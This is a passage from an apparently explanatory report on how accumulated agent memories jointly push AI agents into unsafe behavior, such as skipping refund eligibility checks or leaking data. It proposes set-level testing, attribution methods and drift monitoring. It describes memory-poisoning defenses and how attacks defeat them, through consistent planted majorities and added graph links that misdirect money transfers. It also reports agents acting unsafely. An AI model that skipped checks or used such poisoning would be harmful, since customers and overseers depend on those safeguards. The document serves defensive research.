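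When an agent retrieves a handful of entries, their joint effect on its behavior probably comes mostly from their content. Once the memory runs to thousands of words, the amount of text may add to the effect. In either case, a reviewer who reads one entry at a time may find nothing to reject.

### Identical verdicts, different behavior

Entry-by-entry review can miss joint effects, whatever causes them, because the reviewer judges each entry alone, while the agent's behavior depends on the task and all the entries it retrieves. Two memory stores can therefore receive the same verdicts on every entry and still produce different behavior.

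Take two entries, $a$ and $b$, and a task on which the agent behaves safely if it reads either one but not if it reads both. The kitchen shop's hospital and discount-code notes were meant to work like this. Write $v(e)$ for the verdict on an entry $e$. An entry-by-entry reviewer approves a store only if it approves everything in it:

$$\text{approve}(M) \iff v(e) = \text{approve for every } e \in M$$

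A reviewer who checks entries one at a time and approves both the store $\{a\}$ and the store $\{b\}$ has also approved $\{a, b\}$, which is unsafe. The reviewer can block the pair only by rejecting $a$ or $b$, each of which is harmless on its own.

This argument holds even for a careful reviewer who knows the task in advance and can predict the agent perfectly. It follows from what the reviewer is allowed to consider, as do the formal limits on checkers.

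The experiments include real examples of this problem. A reviewer checking the coding agents' memory one entry at a time would probably have approved the workflow note and each of the routine notes. That reviewer would then have approved both the store with only the workflow note, which never led to a leak, and the full store, which led to a leak in one probe out of five.

Consolidation is an even clearer example, because the records can be identical. Zhang and colleagues had models write lessons from the same correct records of household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, given either all at once or in batches. Agents did 17 to 38 percentage points worse with the lessons written batch by batch. Approving every record doesn't determine which set of lessons the agent will end up with.

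A reviewer who checks an entry when the agent writes it also doesn't know what task the agent will use it for. With its permission notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 57% to 97% of runs, depending on the category of task, so no single verdict on a note can describe the risk across all tasks.

### Ten small pushes

The two entries above have a conjunctive effect. Additive effects are less dramatic but may be more common, and an invented numerical example shows why reviewers would miss them.

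The calculation uses log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of an event's odds. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 2% chance gives odds of $0.02/0.98$, or 1 to 49. Log-odds are convenient because adding influences on this scale can never push a probability below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose that an agent with no relevant entries skips a required check 2% of the time, and that each of ten entries adds 0.4 to the log-odds of skipping it. With $n$ of these entries in its input, the agent skips the check with probability $p_n$, where

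$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} + 0.4\,n$$

Each entry multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

| Entries in the input | Chance of skipping the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 10 | 53% |

Suppose the shop tests for the problem. It should expect about two skipped checks in 100 runs with no entries and about three in 100 runs with one entry, a difference too small to detect reliably with so few runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, the shop would need roughly 4,200 runs with the entry and as many without it. Testing all ten entries one by one would therefore take about 46,000 runs, even if the tests shared one set of runs without entries. The shop could detect the effect of all ten together with only about 20 runs, ten with the entries and ten without.

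A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. To keep the chance of a skipped check below 5% when the agent reads ten entries, the shop could let each entry add no more than about 0.095 to the log-odds, which would raise a 2% chance to 2.2%. Measuring an effect that small would take about 85,000 runs of each kind. A reviewer relying on judgment instead would have to reject almost anything that makes quick service look good, including the note that the shop's own courier once lost a return for two weeks, which would be useful if the courier lost another.

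In this example, the chance is about 4% with two of the ten entries in the input, which is acceptable, and about 6% with three, which isn't. The right decision is to let the agent read any two, not to delete all ten. But if the entries are equally harmless, a consistent reviewer has to give them all the same verdict, and can only keep all ten or none.

Deleting entries can make the agent skip the check more often. Suppose the store also holds five notes about ordinary refusals, each of which subtracts 0.4. With all 15 notes in its input, the agent skips the check 13% of the time. If a reviewer removes the five refusal notes because they contain nothing new, the rate rises to 53%. Each deletion looks reasonable on its own, and a filter that automatically rejects uninformative entries would have the same effect.

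### Whether evidence in a model's input adds up

The example assumes that every entry adds the same amount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They gave language models up to 128 exchanges in which the user asks whether the model would say a certain statement, and the answer fits a particular personality, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They then asked about a new statement and measured the probability of an answer that fits the same personality.

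The results follow a simple formula. If $N$ is the number of examples and $p$ is the probability of a matching answer, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the model's starting log-odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the examples, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. With $\alpha = 0$, every example counts equally, and this is the formula used for the ten entries.

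In practice, later examples have less effect than earlier ones. If memory entries behave the same way, the 53% figure is too high. With an invented value of $\alpha = 0.3$, for instance, ten entries would raise the chance of a skipped check to only 13%, but it would still pass 50% at 26 entries and reach about 61% at 30.

The formula also predicts sudden changes. In the table above, the first entry raises the chance of a skipped check by one percentage point and the tenth raises it by ten, although both add the same 0.4. Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern in their models, which changed little over the first examples and then quickly switched to the new personality. So a shop that finds its agent safe with three entries has learned little about how it will behave with twelve.

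The switch comes at the point where the log-odds reach zero:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This point depends on where the model starts. The researchers changed the starting point by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it toward or away from the personality. Models steered toward it needed fewer examples to switch, and models steered away needed more. By the same logic, an agent that starts with a 0.2% chance of skipping the check would reach only about 10% with the shop's ten entries.

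Across the five personalities and outlooks tested on Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with data held back from the fitting. But that data came from different strengths of steering, not different numbers of examples, so this is a weaker test of how examples add up than it may appear. The formula also describes averages over many runs better than single runs.

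There are more serious reasons to be cautious about applying the formula to memory. In the experiments, all the examples in an input encouraged the same behavior, whereas a real store mixes notes that encourage a behavior with notes that discourage it. The theory implies that contrary examples would subtract from the effect, as the refusals do in the shop's example, but the experiments didn't test this. The examples also showed the exact behavior the researchers measured, while the shop's notes only hint at the behavior. And because the formula counts examples regardless of their content, it can't represent a conjunctive effect.

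Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The one larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, followed the same formula but adopted the personality after only a few examples, so its greater size didn't make it more resistant.

Memory experiments with newer models partly support the additive example, whose assumption of small, equal effects fits GPT-5.4 fairly well but Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly. In Dabas and colleagues' tests, five or six memories of an impatient user raised GPT-5.4's share of degraded settings from about 7% to 31%. That is an average increase of 0.30 to 0.36 in log-odds per memory, close to the 0.4 assumed here. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one or two such memories added about 4.6 in log-odds, and the rest added almost nothing.

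### What checking single entries can still do

Entry-by-entry review can't guarantee a safe store, but the argument doesn't show that such review is useless or that joint effects cause most of the harm. In the experiments on waivers and test repairs, one note was enough to cause harm, and a reviewer who compares a note with the session behind it can often see that it goes too far. When Liang and colleagues had two more models rate how broad the notes were, each model's ratings were within one level of the first model's on at least 94% of the notes. Reviewers can therefore be fairly consistent about breadth, even though breadth was a poor guide to which notes did harm.

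A reviewer can also rewrite an entry instead of rejecting it. The kettle note would be safer if it recorded that the agent had looked up the order and found it eligible. If such edits cut each push in the example from 0.4 to 0.1, ten entries would raise the chance of a skipped check to about 5% instead of 53%. The reviewer would reduce the joint effect while reading each entry on its own. Nobody has measured how much such edits help, and narrow-looking notes have also done harm, so the benefit may be limited.

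The argument also applies only to reviews that ignore the other entries. A person who opens the whole memory file, or a filter that compares each new entry with the stored ones, is already reviewing the entries together to some extent. Such a review can in principle detect joint effects, but a reviewer who habitually reads notes line by line may still miss them.

### A precedent in the rules on secrecy

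Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI agents did. Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets out how US officials classify national security information. Section 1.7(e) allows them to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the normal standards for classification and that the separate items don't reveal.

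In an invented example, a hotel booking, a delivery address and a purchase request for spare parts could each be harmless to publish, but together they might show where the air force is testing a new aircraft. An official who cleared the three documents one at a time would release the secret without misjudging any of them. To prevent this, the order lets officials classify the collection while the items in it stay unclassified.

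The rule fits conjunctive effects well, especially Yang and colleagues' example of the clinic appointment. It fits additive effects less well. The ten entries in the shop example reveal nothing together that they don't reveal separately, so an official applying section 1.7(e) would have no grounds to restrict them.

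## What a review of whole sets of entries would need

A set-level review judges memory entries by their combined effect on the agent's behavior, so it has to run the agent and observe what it does. Reading the entries together may not be enough, because ten notes about good service can look innocent even as a set. This differs from classifying a compilation of documents, where an official can find the secret by reading them side by side. Most of the methods for a set-level review already exist in software testing, quality control and research on explaining model outputs.

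### Choosing which sets to test

A store of 200 entries contains 19,900 pairs and about 2.5 billion sets of five, but the agent's search will never produce most of them. If the shop logs the retrieved set for every request, it can test the most common sets first and add a random sample of the rest. If an agent loads its whole memory file, there is only one set to test at any given time.

Logs contain only the combinations that past requests produced. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a report from the US standards institute, suggests a way to measure what they miss by calculating the share of possible pairs, triples and larger combinations that a collection of tests covers. A set of five notes contains ten pairs, so 120 logged sets cover at most 1,200 of the 19,900 possible pairs. That may be fine if the missing pairs are about unrelated subjects. But if 30 of the notes concern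 refunds, the shop should want most of their 435 pairs covered, since an unusual request could bring any two of them together.

Software testers fill such gaps with covering arrays, which pack many combinations into each test. This approach relies on NIST's observation that one or two factors trigger most software failures, and that no failure it has seen involved more than six. If that limit holds, NIST argues, testing every combination of up to six factors is in some sense equivalent to testing everything.

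The reduction in tests can be very large. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every combination of any two on/off factors, which is 11 for 200 entries. One test loads no entries. Each entry appears in a different set of six of the other ten tests, and there are 210 such sets, enough for 200 entries. Any two of these sets overlap, so every pair of entries appears together at least once. No two sets are identical, so each entry in a pair also appears without the other.

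However, those ten tests load about 120 entries each, which suits an agent that reads its whole file but not one that retrieves five entries. Covering all the pairs with sets of five takes at least 1,990 sets, or at least 44 for the 30 refund notes alone.

Agents are also less predictable than most software. An agent may skip a check in only one run out of ten, so each set needs repeated runs. Nobody has shown that six entries is a safe limit for memory. In the example of ten small pushes, the agent still made the check more often than not with eight entries in its input.

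It would probably take the least work to run the agent with each whole retrieved set first, compare its behavior with the no-memory baseline, and test smaller subsets only if the behavior differs. This can miss notes that cancel each other out. A set with three notes favoring refunds and three favoring refusals may look safe, but the agent may retrieve only the refund notes for the next request.

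### Probes that set one priority against another

A general accuracy test would probably miss the shop's problem, because an agent that skips the eligibility check still gets most refunds right. The probes need to be tasks where two priorities conflict, such as the blender request, where the customer wants a fast answer but a correct one takes longer.

The shop could turn that request into several probes, with returns at 31, 38 and 60 days, because notes are likely to change close decisions first. It also needs requests where acting quickly is right, such as a cracked kettle returned within a week. Otherwise an agent that sends everything to a supervisor would get a perfect score.

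The score should come from checking in the action log whether the agent looked up the delivery date before it paid. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that asking the agent about its priorities is less reliable.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' protocol of running fixed probes on a frozen memory store would work here without changes. The shop would save a dated copy of the store each month, then run the probes on every copy and on the no-memory baseline. The copies are only text, so they take up almost no space. If the provider updates the model, the shop has to rerun the probes on the old copies too, or it can't tell whether a change in behavior came from the memory or the model.

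Logs can also help reviewers explain single runs. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) sets out a rubric for deciding whether an entry influenced an action. The reviewer needs visible evidence, such as a statement by the agent or a later use of the entry's content, and records no verdict without it. In one example, an agent notes that a retry loop never waits and plans to add a delay. The rubric counts this as acting on the entry that recommended the delay, even though a capable agent could have thought of it without the entry.

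This works best for conjunctive effects, where the agent's reasoning may cite both notes. But ten notes that each push the agent slightly toward a quick refund may leave no trace in the log.

### Finding out which entries are responsible

Once a probe shows a change in the agent's behavior, the shop has to find which notes cause it. If any three of five notes are enough to cause the change, removing one or two at a time won't identify them, because the remaining notes still produce it. Removing about half the notes at random works better.

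Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method of this kind for tracing a model's answer to parts of its input:

1. Split the input into sources, such as sentences or, in this case, memory entries.
2. Remove each source with a probability of one half, and measure how likely the model is to give its original answer from what remains.
3. Repeat this with different random removals, typically 32 times.
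4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the original answer from which sources were present.

If $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, and $v_i$ is 1 when source $i$ is present and 0 when it isn't, the fitted model is

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the source's score. The example of ten small pushes has the same form, with every weight equal to 0.4.

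In one case, 32 removals were enough for an input of 98 sentences. This number can be enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sources, and the fitting method favors explanations with few sources. The method is therefore weaker when many small effects add up, because it may set their weights to zero.

The method also needs the model's probabilities. If they aren't available, the shop would have to rerun the agent several times for each removal, which could easily increase the number of runs from 32 to several hundred.

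Random removals find the effect that single and paired removals miss. The next table uses the three invented cases from before and scores an unchecked refund as 1 and any other outcome as 0. For simplicity, the linear model is fitted directly to this score, using all subsets.

| Case | Effect of removing one note | Weight of each note in the linear fit | Average pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
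| Both needed | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Any three of five | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

In the last case, a run that includes a given note leads to a refund if at least two of the other four notes are present, which happens in 11 of 16 subsets. A run without that note leads to a refund only if at least three of the other four are present, which happens in 5 of 16. The difference between these two fractions is 0.375.

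Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. If any one of ten notes is enough to produce a behavior, the behavior stops only when all ten are removed. Random removal does that about once in 1,024 tries, so 32 tries would probably show no effect.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handle this better. A note's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the notes are added one at a time in random order. Whichever of the ten notes comes first causes the refund, so each gets a tenth of the credit. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their own method was better at finding the influential sources than a standard way of estimating Shapley values, especially with few runs.

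A linear fit also can't distinguish the first two cases in the table, where each note has a weight of 0.5. For that, the shop needs interactions. The Shapley interaction value for notes $i$ and $j$ averages the pairwise difference from the removal tests over every possible set $S$ of the other notes:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)\Big]$$

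Here $n$ is the number of notes and $f$ is the score when a given set of notes is in the input. The sign has the same meaning as in the pairwise removal tests. When any three of five notes are enough to produce the behavior, the value for each pair is zero, because the two notes complete each other in some sets and duplicate each other in an equal share of sets. The pattern appears only in interactions among three or more notes.

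Earlier methods could calculate interactions for only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and choosing which inputs to remove so that a decoding algorithm can find those interactions. It still needs around 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They train a set of decision trees to predict the model's response to random removals, then identify the interactions from the trees. They tested the method on texts of 64 to 128 sentences and of 256 to 512 words, mostly with small language models. At the rates they used, a 200-entry file would take roughly 3,000 to 12,000 runs.

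ProxySPEX relies on interactions among larger groups of inputs being accompanied by effects from smaller groups of the same inputs. Butler and colleagues found that this was usually true in the two tasks where they checked. It is also true when a behavior needs both of two notes, since each note also has its own weight. It is less true when any three of five notes are enough, because triples interact but pairs don't, so ProxySPEX might do worse in that case.

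A developer can test every subset of a small retrieved set, since five entries have only 32 subsets and ten have 1,024. Most agents therefore don't need the faster methods, which matter mainly for agents that load a whole file. Developers can also save money by testing removals on a smaller model, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller models gave less faithful results. Using a smaller model could be especially misleading here because models respond so differently to the same memories.

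### Noticing gradual change

A memory that changes a little each month may never produce a suspicious month. Factories have the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, and one of their solutions is a running total called a cumulative sum. Let $d_t$ be the rise in skipped checks over the no-memory baseline in month $t$, and $a$ an allowance for noise. The total is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + d_t - a)$$

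and the shop investigates when it passes a threshold. Unlike the running count of violations on the Enron mail, this total can fall, because a month with no real change subtracts the allowance.

In the following invented example, the baseline is 2%, the allowance is one percentage point and the threshold is five.

| Month | Checks skipped | Rise over baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 | 0 |
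| 2 | 4% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 6% | 4 | 9 |

The alarm goes off in month 5, although the rate never rises by more than one point in a month. With 500 probe runs a month, a one-point change could easily be chance. Comparing each copy with the previous one would therefore miss the trend, because each new baseline would already include the earlier increases.

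The shop should keep a separate total for each kind of probe. If the agent becomes hastier with refunds and more cautious with discounts, the two changes could cancel out and leave a single total at zero.

Counting or screening new entries is a poor substitute for measuring behavior. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared giving an agent a claim all at once with spreading it over time. With the claim spread out, later failures rose from 49.5% to as much as 53.3% in one agent and from 44.5% to 47.9% in OpenClaw, while the share of runs in which the agents saved the claim barely changed. The increases are small and could be noise, but if they are real, a monitor that checks only what agents save would miss them.

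### Repairing a store with no faulty entry

Ding and colleagues propose a strict standard for agents that keep learning. A developer who traces a later failure to an earlier update must be able to identify that update, withdraw its authority, and undo it along with everything derived from it. This standard works well when the cause is a single bad rule, but an additive effect has no single update to undo. Restoring an older copy of the whole store would work, but the agent would lose everything useful it has learned since.

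Restoring lost conditions is less drastic. The kettle note could say that the agent checked the order first, and the hospital note could say that late returns without a reason still go to a supervisor. None of the experiments described here tested whether such edits reduce a joint effect. A model that makes the edits may also introduce errors. Liu and Zhao found that recovering missing evidence helped checkers keep valid notes, but that the checkers still rejected unsupported notes inconsistently.

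Retrieving fewer entries has better support, from tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, although it can reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. It also won't help if a single remaining entry is enough to cause the harm.

The shop could instead balance what the agent reads by adding records of refusals, which made Zhao and colleagues' agents safer but less useful. A different rule for storing entries might prevent the imbalance. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) proposes storing an entry whenever the memory doesn't already contain an equivalent one, regardless of how the task turned out. When an agent chooses what to store based on success, features that merely accompany success can look like its cause. Under the proposed rule, the agent would store the shop's ordinary refusals as readily as its five-star refunds. However, the rule excludes only entries whose numerical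 representations match exactly, so the store would grow quickly. A search that favors past successes could also still leave the refusals out of the agent's input.

Rebuilding notes from the original records is the best-tested repair for lessons that no longer state the conditions under which they apply. It worked well in Cerruti and colleagues' main test, though the benefit depended on timing. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) suggests that using a better model does not remove the need to keep the records. In a small test on eight problems, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the summaries instead of Llama 3.1 8B raised the recovery score on arithmetic from 0.38 to 0.88. But in a system that extracts separate facts, the same change lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.12, and the stronger model invented more numbers. Keeping and verifying the source was the only remedy that worked across memory designs.

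These tests covered competence and permissions. The shop's six notes are a harder case because they are already accurate. Rebuilding them from the transcripts would help only if the model looked for what the notes left out, such as the eligibility checks and the ordinary refusals. A shop that deletes its transcripts after writing the notes can't do this.

### Defenses that already compare entries

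Some security tools already examine more than one entry at a time. They wait until the agent retrieves its memories because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a tool that checks entries as they are written has to either admit each plausible entry or block harmless information.

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the conclusions that different memories suggest. For each retrieved entry, the agent's model writes out the reasoning that leads from that entry to the current request. The system removes entries whose reasoning departs too far from the rest and stores that reasoning as a lesson. Before acting, the agent checks its plan against these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake. The defense reduced the success of planted attacks by over 95% on several benchmarks.

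Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is sound and that only a few entries are malicious. The shop's notes break this assumption because each one is sound, yet they all point toward a refund. If the agent retrieved five of them along with a record of one ordinary refusal, the refusal would be the outlier, and the defense might remove the only entry that encouraged caution.

A-MemGuard also derives each line of reasoning from one entry at a time, so it compares entries without testing them together. The conclusion that late refunds are routine would never appear, because it needs both the hospital note and the discount-code note.

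According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the defense fails when an attacker adds enough consistent entries to form a majority. Pan and colleagues had to skip the comparison in their adapted version when there was only one record, as happens after an agent condenses its notes into a single lesson. *MEMSAD* (2026) notes that the defense adds overhead to every request, and that this overhead grows with the number of retrieved entries.

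Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* examines the circumstances in which entries were written. The system flags groups of entries that share a writer, arrive in a burst or come from overlapping contexts, and sends borderline groups to a model judge. Across 12 attacks, it raised median recall from 0.30 to 1.00 while making about two-thirds fewer calls to the judge. Its guarantee limits false alarms to about 8% of clean groups on average. When entries were judged one at a time, recall was 0.31 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and zero with a smaller Mistral model.

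Entries that accumulate innocently lack these signs of coordination. The kitchen shop's agent wrote its six notes over several months, after unrelated conversations. The notes share a writer, but so does every other entry in the agent's memory, so MemShield would have to flag all of the entries or none of them.

In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) ask whether influence can build up through repeated writes. They study memories that link records in a network and use the links to select what to retrieve. Someone who can add links may change which genuine records the agent reads without adding any text to its input.

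The accumulability criterion, first stated in June 2026, has two conditions. New links must be able to shift a substantial share of whatever determines which records are selected, and that share must exceed the margin by which the correct record keeps its place. Personalized PageRank, which ranks records by following links outward from the request, can meet both conditions. A system cannot meet both if it chooses candidates by content and then gives links a limited role in reordering them, however heavily it relies on links within that limit.

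In one test, added links misdirected 28 of 499 simulated money transfers. A check on the source of each retrieved record stopped none of them, because all the records were genuine. Repeating the search without the untrusted links prevented all 28.

Repetition can do similar damage without any new facts. One of the systems ranks facts by how often they have come up. Fei and colleagues resubmitted genuine facts on questions where ten repetitions were enough to displace the right one. The agent then failed 70% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 2% after ordinary additions. An honest agent that kept recording the same quick refunds could conceivably crowd out its records of refusals, so developers have good reason to cap these counts.

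The criterion covers only which records reach the agent, not what the agent does after reading them together. Its defense also depends on separating trusted links from untrusted ones. In the kitchen shop, the agent wrote every note and every link. Repeating the search would therefore return the same notes, and the customer would still get a refund for the blender.
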